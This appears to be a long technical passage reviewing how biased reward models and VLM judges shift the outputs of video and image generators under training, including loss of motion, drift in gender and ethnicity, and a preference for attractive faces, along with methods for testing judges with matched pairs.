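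The test also needs some pairs with an obvious difference in quality, such as a sharp clip and a blurred one, because a judge that gives every clip the same score would otherwise pass. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left out one candidate judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, because it reported zero errors of every kind for every clip.

A gap of zero can also mean that the judge missed the attribute. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that VLMs given an original image and an altered one don't always identify what changed. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% correct on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. People did well on both versions, so the images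 can't have been ambiguous, which is a good reason to test people on the same pairs as the judge. If a VLM judge can answer questions, the developer can ask it which of the two videos has people in it.

The test should also vary the wording of the prompt. In one example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a model completing a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom changed its answer from "nose" to "face" when "up to her" became "in front of her", even though the image was the same. A judge's preference for people could similarly depend on whether the prompt mentions a "market", a "bazaar" or "market stalls". Four or five wordings per pair are enough to see whether the gap keeps its sign.

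Some judges look at both videos at once and name the better one. They need every pair in both orders, because the answer may depend on which video comes first. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a bias related to answer order in judges of text. (Human raters need the same precaution, with the two versions on random sides of the screen.)

The last control is a scorer that wasn't trained on human preferences, such as plain CLIP or BLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text. If CLIP also scores the market with people higher than the one without for the neutral prompt, some of the judge's gap may come from prompt fit. If CLIP scores the two alike and the judge doesn't, preference training is the more likely source. CLIP isn't neutral, though, because it was trained on captioned images from the web, where pictures of markets presumably tend to have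 people in them.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model has made 200 pairs of market videos, and each pair has one video with people and one without. The judge scores the version with people higher in 132 pairs, or 66%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 72%. One rater votes on each pair, and the version with people gets 104 votes, or 52%, with an interval of 45% to 59%.

Because the judge and the raters saw the same pairs, their choices should be compared pair by pair. Suppose they disagree on 70 of 200 pairs, with the judge choosing the video with people in 49 of them and the rater choosing it in 21. The judge then chooses people 14 percentage points more often than the raters do, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

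Still, 14 points overstates the judge's error. The judge picks whichever video has the higher score, however small the margin, whereas raters vary. If 53 out of every 100 raters would choose the version with people in every pair, a perfectly accurate judge would pick it every time, and the comparison would show a difference of 47 points. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a fairer comparison. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out, a difference in score of $d$ corresponds to a probability $\sigma(d)$ that a person prefers the higher-scoring output. Suppose the differences average 0.9 in favour of people, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Applying the formula to each pair and averaging gives a prediction that raters will choose people about 63% of the time. They did so 52% of the time, and even the top of their interval is 59%. The judge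 therefore does overrate people, by about 11 points rather than 14. (The conversion works only for a judge that learned with the Bradley–Terry loss, and only if nobody has rescaled its scores since.)

The average of 0.9 has an interval of 0.6 to 1.2. If the spread within a prompt is 1.5, the preference is 0.6 spreads, with an interval of 0.4 to 0.8. The developer can use this to predict drift. If 10% of the starting model's market videos have people in them, GRPO in large groups with β = 0.5 would bring the share to about 27% at its optimum, and the preference interval gives a range of 20% to 36%. At β = 0.1, the predicted share is 98%.

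The win rate alone is not enough to calculate these figures. If a judge scores people higher in 66% of pairs, the average difference in score is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the differences. The average difference is 0.9 here, but with the same win rate it would be only 0.02 in closely edited pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.05.

Raters may still prefer people, since their interval reaches 59%. The gap may also come from something other than the people, such as camera distance, which the generator may have changed too when it made these pairs. The result applies only to markets. If the 200 pairs come from only 20 prompts, the intervals are too narrow, because pairs from one prompt tend to agree. Drawing whole prompts at random when computing the interval corrects this.

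A test with too few pairs can also miss a real preference. The developer needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A preference of that size still matters because GRPO can turn a small difference between near-equal videos into a full-sized update. Testing many attributes can also produce false positives. With 20 attributes and 95% intervals, an average of one attribute will look like a preference by chance, so the developer should repeat any positive result on new pairs before acting on it.

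### What tests of existing judges have found

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that simple visual changes inflated the scores given by all eight VLM judges it tested.

The most direct evidence of a preference for polish comes from *Position* (2026), in which Guo, Qian and colleagues argue against training image generators towards one general standard of beauty. They had a VLM rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to ask for things that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or blur. Several generators then made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, and the judges scored both images against the rewritten caption. A large VLM, whose verdicts agreed well with human ratings, supplied the correct answers.

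HPSv3 picked the right image only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its predecessor HPSv2.1 reached 57%, and the original HPS reached 84%, so accuracy fell with each version. CLIP and BLIP reached 91% and 97%, so the requests were not too complicated for a small model to match to an image. Guo and colleagues point to how HPSv3's training data was chosen. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which removed the pairs on which tastes differ.

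Their photograph test is larger but harder to interpret. It uses 2,928 deliberately rough photographs from a photography platform, with effects such as film grain, motion blur or extreme exposure. For each photograph, an image generator made a clean picture from a caption that described the content but not the effect. HPSv3, whose scores mostly run from 0 to 15, scored both images against a caption that asked for the effect and gave the clean, wrong image 5.90 points more on average. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of worn or faulty film. But the rough images were all real photographs and the clean ones were all generated, so the gap combines a preference for polish with any preference for generated images. Guo and colleagues report that the gap stays large for images from two generators whose output looks less polished, which makes it less likely that the difference between real and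 generated images explains the whole gap.

A smaller test used pairs of images in which an editor had turned a happy face into an angry, fearful or sad one. The judges had to pick the image that matched a prompt asking for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose correctly in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. The negative face was always the edited one, so a penalty on editing traces would produce the same pattern as a preference for happy faces. Starting half the pairs from an angry face would have separated the two explanations.

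In all three tests, the prompt asked for the quality that HPSv3 marked down, so the preference for polish outweighed the deduction for ignoring the prompt. Most training prompts don't mention style, so no such deduction applies to them. The tests used still images and didn't include VideoAlign, so they make a preference for polish in video judges plausible but don't measure it.

Cao and colleagues compared 16 VLMs as judges of physical realism. Each VLM described in its own words the errors it noticed in 200 generated videos. A language model turned each VLM's descriptions into a list of error types, then revised the list to bring that VLM's scores closer to human ratings. Of the 16 final lists, 15 cover momentum, trajectory and rigidity, but only two cover buoyancy and only two cover surface tension. A judge that ignores buoyancy will not lower the score of a video in which a stone floats,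 so training could let such errors accumulate. But a topic may be missing from a list because few of the 200 videos showed it, so its absence doesn't prove that the judge can't detect such errors.

The judges also differed in overall severity, but the more severe half agreed with human ratings about as well as the less severe half. This difference is mostly harmless in training because it cancels within a group. Differences in what judges attend to do matter, so a developer has to test the particular judge that will be used in training. The method also provides an easy addition to step 1 of the procedure. A developer can ask a VLM judge to describe in its own words what is good and bad about a sample of videos, then add whatever it mentions repeatedly to the list of attributes.

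Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVideoBench*, tested whether a judge favours its own work. In this benchmark, AI agents write code that renders a video, and three panels of VLMs score the results from 1 to 5. Each panel includes a model that also competes as an agent. Diao and colleagues adjusted for each panel's overall strictness, then measured how much higher it scored its own model's videos than the other two panels did. The GPT-5.6 Sol panel favoured its own model's videos by 0.20 points and the Gemini 3.8 Flash panel by 0.16, with intervals that exclude zero. The Gemini 4 Argon panel's difference was 0.03, which is compatible with no preference.

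A fifth of a point is small on a five-point scale, but it can matter because many comparisons are close. In about a third of the pairs, the panels' combined scores for two videos of the same task differed by less than 0.2. The panels agreed with people on only 63% of those pairs, compared with 86% of pairs where the gap was at least 0.5.

The intervals overstate how certain we can be that the 0.16 and 0.20 are self-preference. The Argon panel scored the Claude agents about 0.2 higher than the other panels did, and Sol's videos 0.32 lower, so panels can differ this much without self-interest. Diao and colleagues also attribute part of Flash's 0.16 to its general leniency towards weaker systems. Both figures also compare a panel with other judges rather than with people. When people compared the videos, they chose Flash's 11 points more often than the combined panels did and Sol's 16 points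 less often, so the Flash panel's extra 0.16 may bring it closer to human opinion, while the Sol panel's 0.20 takes it further away.

### Why a clean test doesn't clear a judge

A test covers only the attributes on its list. Text judges have been studied much more than video judges, yet Fein and colleagues still found new problems in five high-quality text judges, including a preference for the style of particular language models. Testing attributes separately could also miss preferences for combinations. For example, a judge might show no preference for people or low sun alone, yet score people in low sun much higher.

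Automated search can add preferences to the list. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, trains a language model to compare two answers with different scores and propose what the judge rewarded. A second model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal is confirmed if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. The explainer then trains on both confirmed and failed proposals to improve its guesses. Across three judges, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals were confirmed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without that training. The preferences it found included padding, more formal wording, and repeating the user's details back to them.

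So far this works on text, where it is comparatively easy to change one feature and leave the rest alone. A video version would depend on an editor, which would leave all the traces described above. Even on text, more than half of the proposals failed. Starting from score differences carries over to video in a simpler form. A developer can generate 16 videos for each prompt, set the judge's top two beside its bottom two, and ask people to describe how they differ. Any difference they mention repeatedly, other than quality or prompt fit, becomes a candidate for matched pairs.

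Matched pairs from the starting model also miss flaws in the judge that only unfamiliar videos trigger, such as mistaking a texture for fine detail. A test with 200 pairs scores 400 videos, while a run of 500 updates, with 32 prompts per update and four videos per prompt, scores 64,000, so such a flaw has far more chances to appear during training. Repeating the test with matched pairs from a checkpoint a few hundred updates into the run catches some of these flaws, because training has already shifted those videos toward what the judge rewards.

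## Loss of motion under training

A preference for stillness has more evidence than any other content preference a video judge might have. Several research groups have trained generators against learned judges and got videos with less motion, often while the judge's score and the measured picture quality rose. They usually measure motion with dynamic degree, a metric from VBench, which is a widely used set of automatic tests for video generators. The metric estimates how far things move from frame to frame and gives the percentage of clips in which the movement passes a threshold. A clip with a little wind in the grass can fall below the threshold, so a dynamic degree near zero doesn't mean that the generator makes only frozen pictures.

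### Why still clips score well

Movement is hard to generate. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pair of clips for one prompt, in which one is almost static but clean and the other has the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. Raters tend to choose the clean clip, if only because of the distorted limbs in the other, and a judge trained on their votes may then score static clips higher even when the moving clip has no errors.

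Training on human votes can reduce a generator's motion even without a judge. Wu and colleagues trained a generator by DPO on about 10,000 human choices. On 419 prompts about people in action, its dynamic degree fell from 83.69 to 72.55, while imaging quality, VBench's score for clean and undistorted frames, rose from 56.26 to 61.20. On a second set of 128 prompts, dynamic degree fell less, from 84.16 to 80.25. The generator lost less motion when the two clips in each training pair had similar motion, so the cause was probably the choice of pairs and not DPO itself.

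Judges that score motion and picture quality separately show the same conflict. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between the two scores, with low-motion clips scoring higher on picture quality. A single overall score then tends to favour clips that move less.

Developers also push the generator towards stillness when they try to prevent flicker. Temporal-consistency metrics compare neighbouring frames and give a higher score the more alike they are. Flicker lowers the score, but so does a person walking across the picture, and a frozen clip gets a perfect score.

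Training a video generator against a judge that scores single frames can reduce motion, even though the judge has no access to motion. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying the image judge ImageReward to randomly chosen frames lowered the motion score by more than 10 percentage points. *Reward-Forcing* attributes the drop to ImageReward measuring texture and fit to the text, but not changes between frames. If frames from moving scenes are blurrier, the generator can raise the judge's score by producing less motion.

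### The motion ladder

The most detailed test of this preference comes from video editing, where a model receives an existing video and an instruction such as changing a person's clothes. The person should keep walking. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* builds a "motion ladder" from each edited video, consisting of four clips of equal length:

- the original edit
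- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times
- a frozen clip, which repeats the first frame throughout

The main test used 120 human-rated edits from VE-Bench, made by eight editing models. One judge combined standard metrics for fit to the instruction, similarity to the source video and temporal consistency. The others were VideoReward and VideoScore, another VLM judge trained on human ratings. The study counted how often one of the three suppressed clips got the highest score. A judge choosing at random would do this 75% of the time, so the pairwise results in the last two columns are easier to interpret.

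| Judge | A suppressed clip scores highest | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| VideoReward | 76% | 35% | 43% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% | 11% | 7% |

The composite score strongly favors still clips, mostly because of its temporal consistency term. Average consistency rose from 0.869 for the original clips to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000 across the three increasing levels of motion suppression. Without the consistency term, the composite ranked a suppressed clip first in 62% of cases, which is below chance.

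VideoScore's 80% is close to chance, and its pairwise results suggest that it barely distinguishes the clips. VideoReward's 76% is also at chance, although it scored hold-2 above the original about two times in three. Its average score for motion quality was 0.52 higher for the frozen clip than for the original, but its average for text fit was 0.59 lower, so the total hardly changed. A developer would count on the motion quality score to protect motion, but it favours removing motion more than the other scores do, so giving it more weight in the reward could reduce motion.

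Within a ladder, VideoReward's motion-quality score is higher for hold-2 than for the original 89% of the time. A simpler check, correlating the score with the amount of movement across different edits, would have missed this because that correlation is slightly positive (+0.15).

The study also had Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose VLM, score ladders from another model, UniVideo, on a scale from 1 to 7. The frozen clips averaged 3.71 and came last for every video, but the originals and the hold-4 clips both averaged 5.29, and the hold-2 clips averaged 5.38. A prompted VLM may well catch a generator whose videos have stopped moving but miss one whose videos are still losing motion.

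In a study with 25 raters and 500 votes, people preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%. They also preferred it in 100% of votes to a clip whose movement came from an unrelated video, so not just any movement satisfied them. On these comparisons, the composite agreed with the majority of raters 32% of the time, VideoReward 53%, and VideoReward's motion-quality score 23%.

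These votes don't quite show that people prefer more movement, because the raters may have been rejecting the stutter. They never saw the frozen clips, and in hold-2 and hold-4 a walking person covers almost the same distance in the same time, only in jerks. A generator that drifts towards stillness would more likely make smooth, slow clips. The study imitated that more closely by slowing clips to a fifth of their speed and blending frames to keep them smooth, but the raters didn't compare those clips. VideoReward's motion-quality score ranked the original above the slowed clip in only 11% of cases, the composite in 34% and VideoScore in 74%. On the unaltered edits, human ratings had almost no correlation with the amount of motion (−0.09).

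### A different result with static copies

Wu and colleagues had earlier run a similar test and got a much better result for VideoReward. They made static copies of 10,000 five-second generated clips by repeating one frame of each clip throughout. VisionReward, another VLM judge, scored the static copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%. On the ladder, VideoReward scored the frozen clip higher 57% of the time.

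Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two judges to how they combine their separate scores. VideoReward averages its scores with equal weights. VisionReward takes its weights from a regression on human choices, in which preference falls with object motion and rises with smoothness, so the weights reflect the raters' preferences. This explanation is plausible, and they call their analysis preliminary, but it can't explain why VideoReward does well in one test and badly in the other.

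The prompts probably explain much of that. Wu and colleagues chose prompts with difficult movement, such as a skateboarder or figure skater jumping. A static copy of such a clip fails the prompt, so VideoReward's text-fit score should fall sharply. But an editing instruction may mention only the new clothes, which a frozen clip shows just as well. Text fit did decrease along the ladder, but only enough to offset the gain in motion quality. The clips also differ. If the older editing models in VE-Bench produce more flicker, freezing their videos removes more visible errors.

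VideoReward's preference for stillness depends on what the prompt asks for and how well the generator handles movement. A developer who trains on prompts like "a mountain lake" can't rely on the result for skateboarding prompts. A judge that rejects a frozen copy may also still prefer slightly slower clips. On the ladder, VideoReward's average score was highest for hold-2, at −1.38, compared with −1.54 for the original and −1.51 for the frozen clip.

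### Fine-tuning a video editor

The video-editing study then trained against some of these rewards, using reward-gradient training through the last denoising step to update a small set of added weights. With the composite as the reward, UniVideo's motion fell by 28% on average. On the videos whose edits initially had real movement, it fell by 61%, while the measured fit to the text rose. However, this subset is tiny. Motion fell in every video in it, and the sign test's p = 0.016 corresponds to six videos.

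The study repeated the training with CogVideoX-2b, an open text-to-video generator, on eight source videos:

| Reward | UniVideo, videos with real motion | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |

Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The reward based on it reduced motion in all eight CogVideoX videos, and the VideoScore reward did so in seven.

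The composite's 19% increase in motion is unexpected, because the same composite had ranked suppressed clips first 97% of the time. The study concludes that the drift depends on the combination of reward and generator but doesn't identify the mechanism. The discrepancy may arise because the ladder holds appearance nearly constant and varies only the motion, while a generator in training can change everything at once. The composite also contains terms for text fit and similarity to the source. If CogVideoX could gain more reward from those terms, training would have favored them first, and the extra motion may have been a side effect. The rewards without such competing terms reduced motion on both generators, which fits this explanation. However, the average covers only eight videos, so one or two large increases could also account for it.

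A ladder therefore measures a pressure towards stillness, but other parts of the reward can outweigh that pressure, so the developer also has to measure motion during the training run.

Best-of-N selection showed no comparable loss of motion. When the study used the rewards to choose among UniVideo edits made with different settings, the winners moved about as much as the rest. This is unsurprising, since none of the candidates resembled the artificially suppressed clips. The absence of motion loss under best-of-N is therefore little evidence about training, because gradient methods can produce clips that never appeared among the starting model's samples. When the study adjusted the starting noise of a single video step by step to raise the temporal part of the composite, motion fell by 55%. The video's fit to the text also improved, and the VLM judge's scores didn't reflect the lost motion.

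### Text-to-video training

Motion has more room to drift in text-to-video generation than in editing, because a prompt often leaves open the movement that a source video would specify. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) reports the most severe case. Training on VideoReward cut a generator's dynamic degree from 54.17 to 2.78, even though the reward included the motion-quality score. Replacing the visual-quality score with HPSv3 raised VBench's overall score from 71.04 to 80.39, but dynamic degree only reached 5.56. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed that hardly anything moved. Adding an explicit reward for motion raised dynamic degree to 75.00.

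Because dynamic degree depends on a threshold, it can fall from 54 to 3 after a more moderate change in the videos. If movement follows a normal distribution across clips, its average has dropped by about two standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 2. At β = 0.1 the penalty is then 0.2, so the change is worthwhile if the judge scores the slower clips more than 0.2 higher.

The loss of motion also depends on the generator. In *OnlineVPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used VideoScore to pick the best and worst of several newly generated videos at each step, then trained on those pairs with DPO. Dynamic degree fell from 55.55 to 39.39 on CogVideoX-2B, but only from 44 to 43 on OpenSora.

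OpenSora was also trained with VideoScore's separate scores as rewards. Training on visual quality lowered dynamic degree to 38. Training on the dynamics score raised it to 57 but made the subjects less consistent, and training on the average of all the scores gave 55. Training on temporal consistency gave 43, so a consistency score from a learned judge doesn't always have the same effect as simple frame-comparison metrics. The largest loss, to 28, came from a run on pairs that VideoScore had ranked before training began, which shows that using fixed pairs doesn't protect a generator from a preference the pairs already contain.

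Zhang and colleagues object that a higher dynamic degree isn't necessarily better. They point to EasyAnimate, which scores 81 on this metric but generates subjects that change appearance from frame to frame. They are right that losing some motion does no harm, because jitter and warping also count as movement. The argument is much weaker when the prompt asks for a dancer and the dancer barely moves, because the video then fails to follow the prompt, however clean its frames are.

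Training on VideoReward doesn't always reduce motion. In *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026), preference pairs built with VideoReward's overall score raised both the dynamic degree and the imaging quality of image-to-video generators. Pairs based on a judge of still images had mixed effects on motion, from a 4% decrease on one model to a 32% increase on another. The task may discourage still clips, because image-to-video generators are meant to animate a given picture, and leaving it still may be a worse response than a still clip would be to a text prompt.

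### Training against a frozen latent judge

Su and colleagues measured the loss of motion at several points in their run against a fixed latent judge, which isn't a VLM. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while dynamic degree, the percentage of test clips counted as moving, fell from 68.06 (49 of 72 clips) to 27.78 (20 of 72). Imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. Subject consistency, which measures whether the subject looks the same throughout a clip, rose from 96.35 to 97.59, as expected when the subject moves less.

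The speed of the decline is less certain. Elsewhere the paper gives results for a fixed judge at step 500 that don't match this run: dynamic degree is almost unchanged, and imaging quality drops much more. The decline itself seems repeatable. Su and colleagues built judges on four different layers of the generator, and dynamic degree eventually fell below 30 with each of them, after 290 to 850 updates.

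Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator's outputs moving outside the range of the judge's training data. At step 1,000, the judge gave generated latents an average score of 0.781 and real ones 0.540. In the judge's input features, the generated latents formed a cluster almost completely separate from the real ones.

The unfamiliar latents may not be why the motion disappeared. The judge learned from ranked pairs of videos, and those rankings may have favoured still clips from the start. The main run also kept the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos as an anchor. Without the anchor, the videos blurred by step 15, developed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100, which looks like the result of a judge scoring inputs unlike its training data. With the anchor, imaging quality fell by less than four points while more than half of the moving clips disappeared,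 and a stable preference for stillness would produce much the same pattern.

Another of their results also suggests that unfamiliar videos aren't the whole explanation. In some runs they kept refitting the judge on the generator's latest videos but left out their other safeguards. Dynamic degree rose above 80 and then fell below 20, even though the judge had recently been trained on videos much like the ones it was scoring. Scoring a motion ladder with the latent judge before the first update would show whether the judge already gave still clips higher scores.

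## Changes in people, faces and style under training

There is much less evidence about changes in people, faces and style than about changes in motion. One reason may be that a program can measure motion directly from pixels, while counting the people shown takes a classifier that guesses gender, ethnicity or attractiveness, and its mistakes affect the result. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared who appeared in a video generator's output before and after training, but it used image judges that score single frames. The other evidence comes from still images. None of it measures how people or style change when a video generator is trained against a VLM judge. It can help identify what to look for in such a run, but can't predict how large the change will be.

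### Gender and ethnicity in a video generator

Cai and colleagues wrote prompts about a person doing one of 42 things, such as baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. In 42 of the prompts the subject is just "a person", and another 294 add one of seven ethnic descriptions, such as "an East Asian person". None of the 336 mentions gender. The generator makes ten videos for each prompt. Three VLMs then label the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and a majority vote decides. The gender score is

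$$\frac{N_{\text{men}} - N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}} + N_{\text{women}}}$$

so 0 means equal numbers and 0.8 means 90% men.

Cai and colleagues started with a faster, distilled version of VideoCrafter-2, an open text-to-video generator. They trained it separately against three CLIP-based judges, passing each judge's gradient back through the decoded frames. They also measured each judge's gender preference on still images from the generator FLUX. For every activity and ethnicity, they made 100 images of men and 100 of women, scored them all against a prompt that did not mention gender, and subtracted the women's average from the men's. The preferences below are in standard deviations of the judge's score, and the shares of men are converted from the gender score.

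| Judge used in training | Judge's preference for men | Videos showing men | Same gender label in every frame | Same ethnicity label in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 90.2% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 95.6% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61.3% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 68.6% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Each run shifted the generator toward its judge's preference. The same happened with two further judges that Cai and colleagues had deliberately taught to prefer men or women, so the judge is very probably the cause of the shift.

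The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. HPSv2.0 multiplied the odds of a man by about 2.4. If drift were proportional to preference, as in the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, HPSv2.1 should have lowered the share of men from 90% to about 89%, but it lowered the share to 61%. The formula is only a rough guide here, because this training used a distillation loss alongside the reward instead of a KL penalty. For many activities, the starting model presumably already showed almost only men, which left HPSv2.0 little room to add more. The preferences are also measured in standard deviations, while the training used raw scores, so a judge with more widely spread scores has a stronger effect on training. Even so, a developer who had seen a preference of −0.10 would probably have dismissed it.

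T2V-Turbo is a public generator distilled from VideoCrafter-2 with a mixture of rewards from HPSv2.1 and two models that match video to text. Its share of men is 91.5%, against 87.9% for VideoCrafter-2, and Cai and colleagues attribute the rise to training on preferences. But their own starting model, distilled without those rewards, was already at 90.2%, so the rewards account for only 1.3 points of the 3.6-point rise. This leaves unexplained why HPSv2.1 sharply cut the share of men when used alone but not in this mixture. The two video-text models may have raised the share of men, or simply outweighed HPSv2.1.

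Cai and colleagues also checked whether the judges' preferences came from the human choices they were trained on, using pairs where one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, the data for HPSv2.0, raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the data for PickScore, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and about 24% for Pick-a-Pic. CLIP, from which both judges started, already had a preference of −0.07, so training on Pick-a-Pic barely changed it. The data for HPSv2.1 isn't public. The evidence that raters' choices shaped the judge, and through it the generator, is therefore fairly convincing for HPSv2.0 but weak for PickScore and HPSv2.1.

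The paper also reports that White people made up 43% of the preferred images in one dataset and 40% in the other, and treats this as a preference. The figures may only reflect who appeared in the images, since if most people in a dataset are White, most of the preferred images will show White people even without a preference.

Ethnicity changed less than gender during training. Converting the published scores back to counts shows that 374 of the 420 videos made from the "a person" prompts showed a White person before training, compared with 364 after training on HPSv2.0, 390 after HPSv2.1 and 371 after PickScore. The published scores make the change after HPSv2.0 look larger than it was. They measure how far a group's share of the videos exceeds an equal share, which depends on how many groups appeared at all. Fewer groups appeared after training, so the equal share rose, and the excess for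 White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37.

The rarer groups declined more. The starting model made 12 videos of Black or East Asian people, and the generator made none after training on HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1. Twelve is a small count given the accuracy of the ethnicity labels. In a check on 400 videos, the VLMs' labels matched the human majority 83% of the time for ethnicity, compared with 99% for gender.

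The last two columns of the table show that portrayals also became steadier within a video. Before training, only 57% of videos kept one ethnicity label through all 16 frames; after training on HPSv2.1, 83% did. Cai and colleagues conclude that training makes a biased portrayal more persistent, and they point to HPSv2.0, where there were more men and almost every video had a constant gender label. Developers also want steady identity, because a face that changes halfway through a video is a visible fault. The cause could be better-drawn faces or less movement, since a person who stands still and faces the camera is easier to label the same way 16 times. Measuring dynamic degree on the same videos would help separate these explanations.

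### Attractive faces

People tend to rate a picture as better made when the face in it is attractive. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this with 47 raters, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. The raters ranked the faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference, then scored each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

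The two real photographs in a set offer the most informative comparison because their image quality should be about equal. Raters tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instructions asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). However, raters judged attractiveness after ranking the images, so ranking a face highly may have led them to call it attractive. If the effect is real, it also complicates the test in which people say which video of a matched pair is better made, because differences between the faces would bias their answers.

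Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from the raters' choices. Generated faces with an average attractiveness of 68 led real faces averaging 34 by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, averaging 64 to the generated faces' 54, they led by only 12 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable because the gap in attractiveness was much smaller in the second match.

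The judges turned out to have a similar preference. Starting from 100 photographs, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes, at four random strengths per attribute, which gave 16,000 images. Every image was scored against the caption "a photo of a face". For four of the five preference-trained judges, the attribute whose strength correlated most with the score was attractiveness:

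| Judge | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

HPSv3 is the only VLM judge in the table. For the two controls, plain CLIP and an older predictor of aesthetic quality, attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture, the correlations generally shrank, but only ImageReward's disappeared. ImageReward may be the least affected because its raters were given instructions about prompt fit, fidelity and harmlessness, with little mention of personal taste.

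An editor that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger, smoother or better lit. For PickScore, "young" and "oval face" ranked close behind attractiveness, so the edits may not have separated these traits. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five judges whose training included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in two separate collections. Attractiveness was also the most persistent of the 40 labels in a regression that removes weak predictors one by one. This suggests the preference isn't just an artefact of editing, although a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in score. A developer would still need matched pairs of faces to measure the preference $b$ for the drift formula.

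Training image generators against these judges produced more attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used reward gradients to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a small generator of celebrity faces against PickScore, each for three epochs. A classifier's estimate of attractiveness trended upwards in both. They also compared 1,000 faces from the second generator before and after training, using the same starting noise. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and faces the classifier had called non-White often became White.

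These shifts aren't independent findings. The attractiveness classifier was trained on people's labels of photographs and matches held-out labels 81% of the time. If the labelers rated young women as more attractive, a generator that shows more young women will score higher on attractiveness even if each face is no better looking than before.

HPSv2.1 and PickScore are also the two judges whose use in training cut the share of men in the generated videos by far more than their measured gender preference predicted. A preference for youthful, conventionally attractive faces could explain the difference, if the generator produces such faces more easily as women. Cai and colleagues didn't measure attractiveness, so this is a guess, but anyone with their videos could test it.

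### Optimising one image at a time

The most dramatic numbers in this literature come from noise optimisation, which does not train the generator. It uses the judge's gradient to adjust the starting noise of a single image, step by step, until the finished image scores higher. The usual method, ReNO, works with generators that turn noise into an image in one step.

Mannering and colleagues applied it to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the judge. The generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. The judge scored the pictures higher even though they matched the prompt less well, so its preference for attractive faces outweighed any penalty for poor prompt fit. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo,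 predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

A smaller run optimised 300 PixArt-α images, a third for attractive faces, a third for unattractive ones and a third for faces of no particular kind. Sixty-one faces changed from male to female, and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face White both before and after, so this run couldn't show a shift in race.

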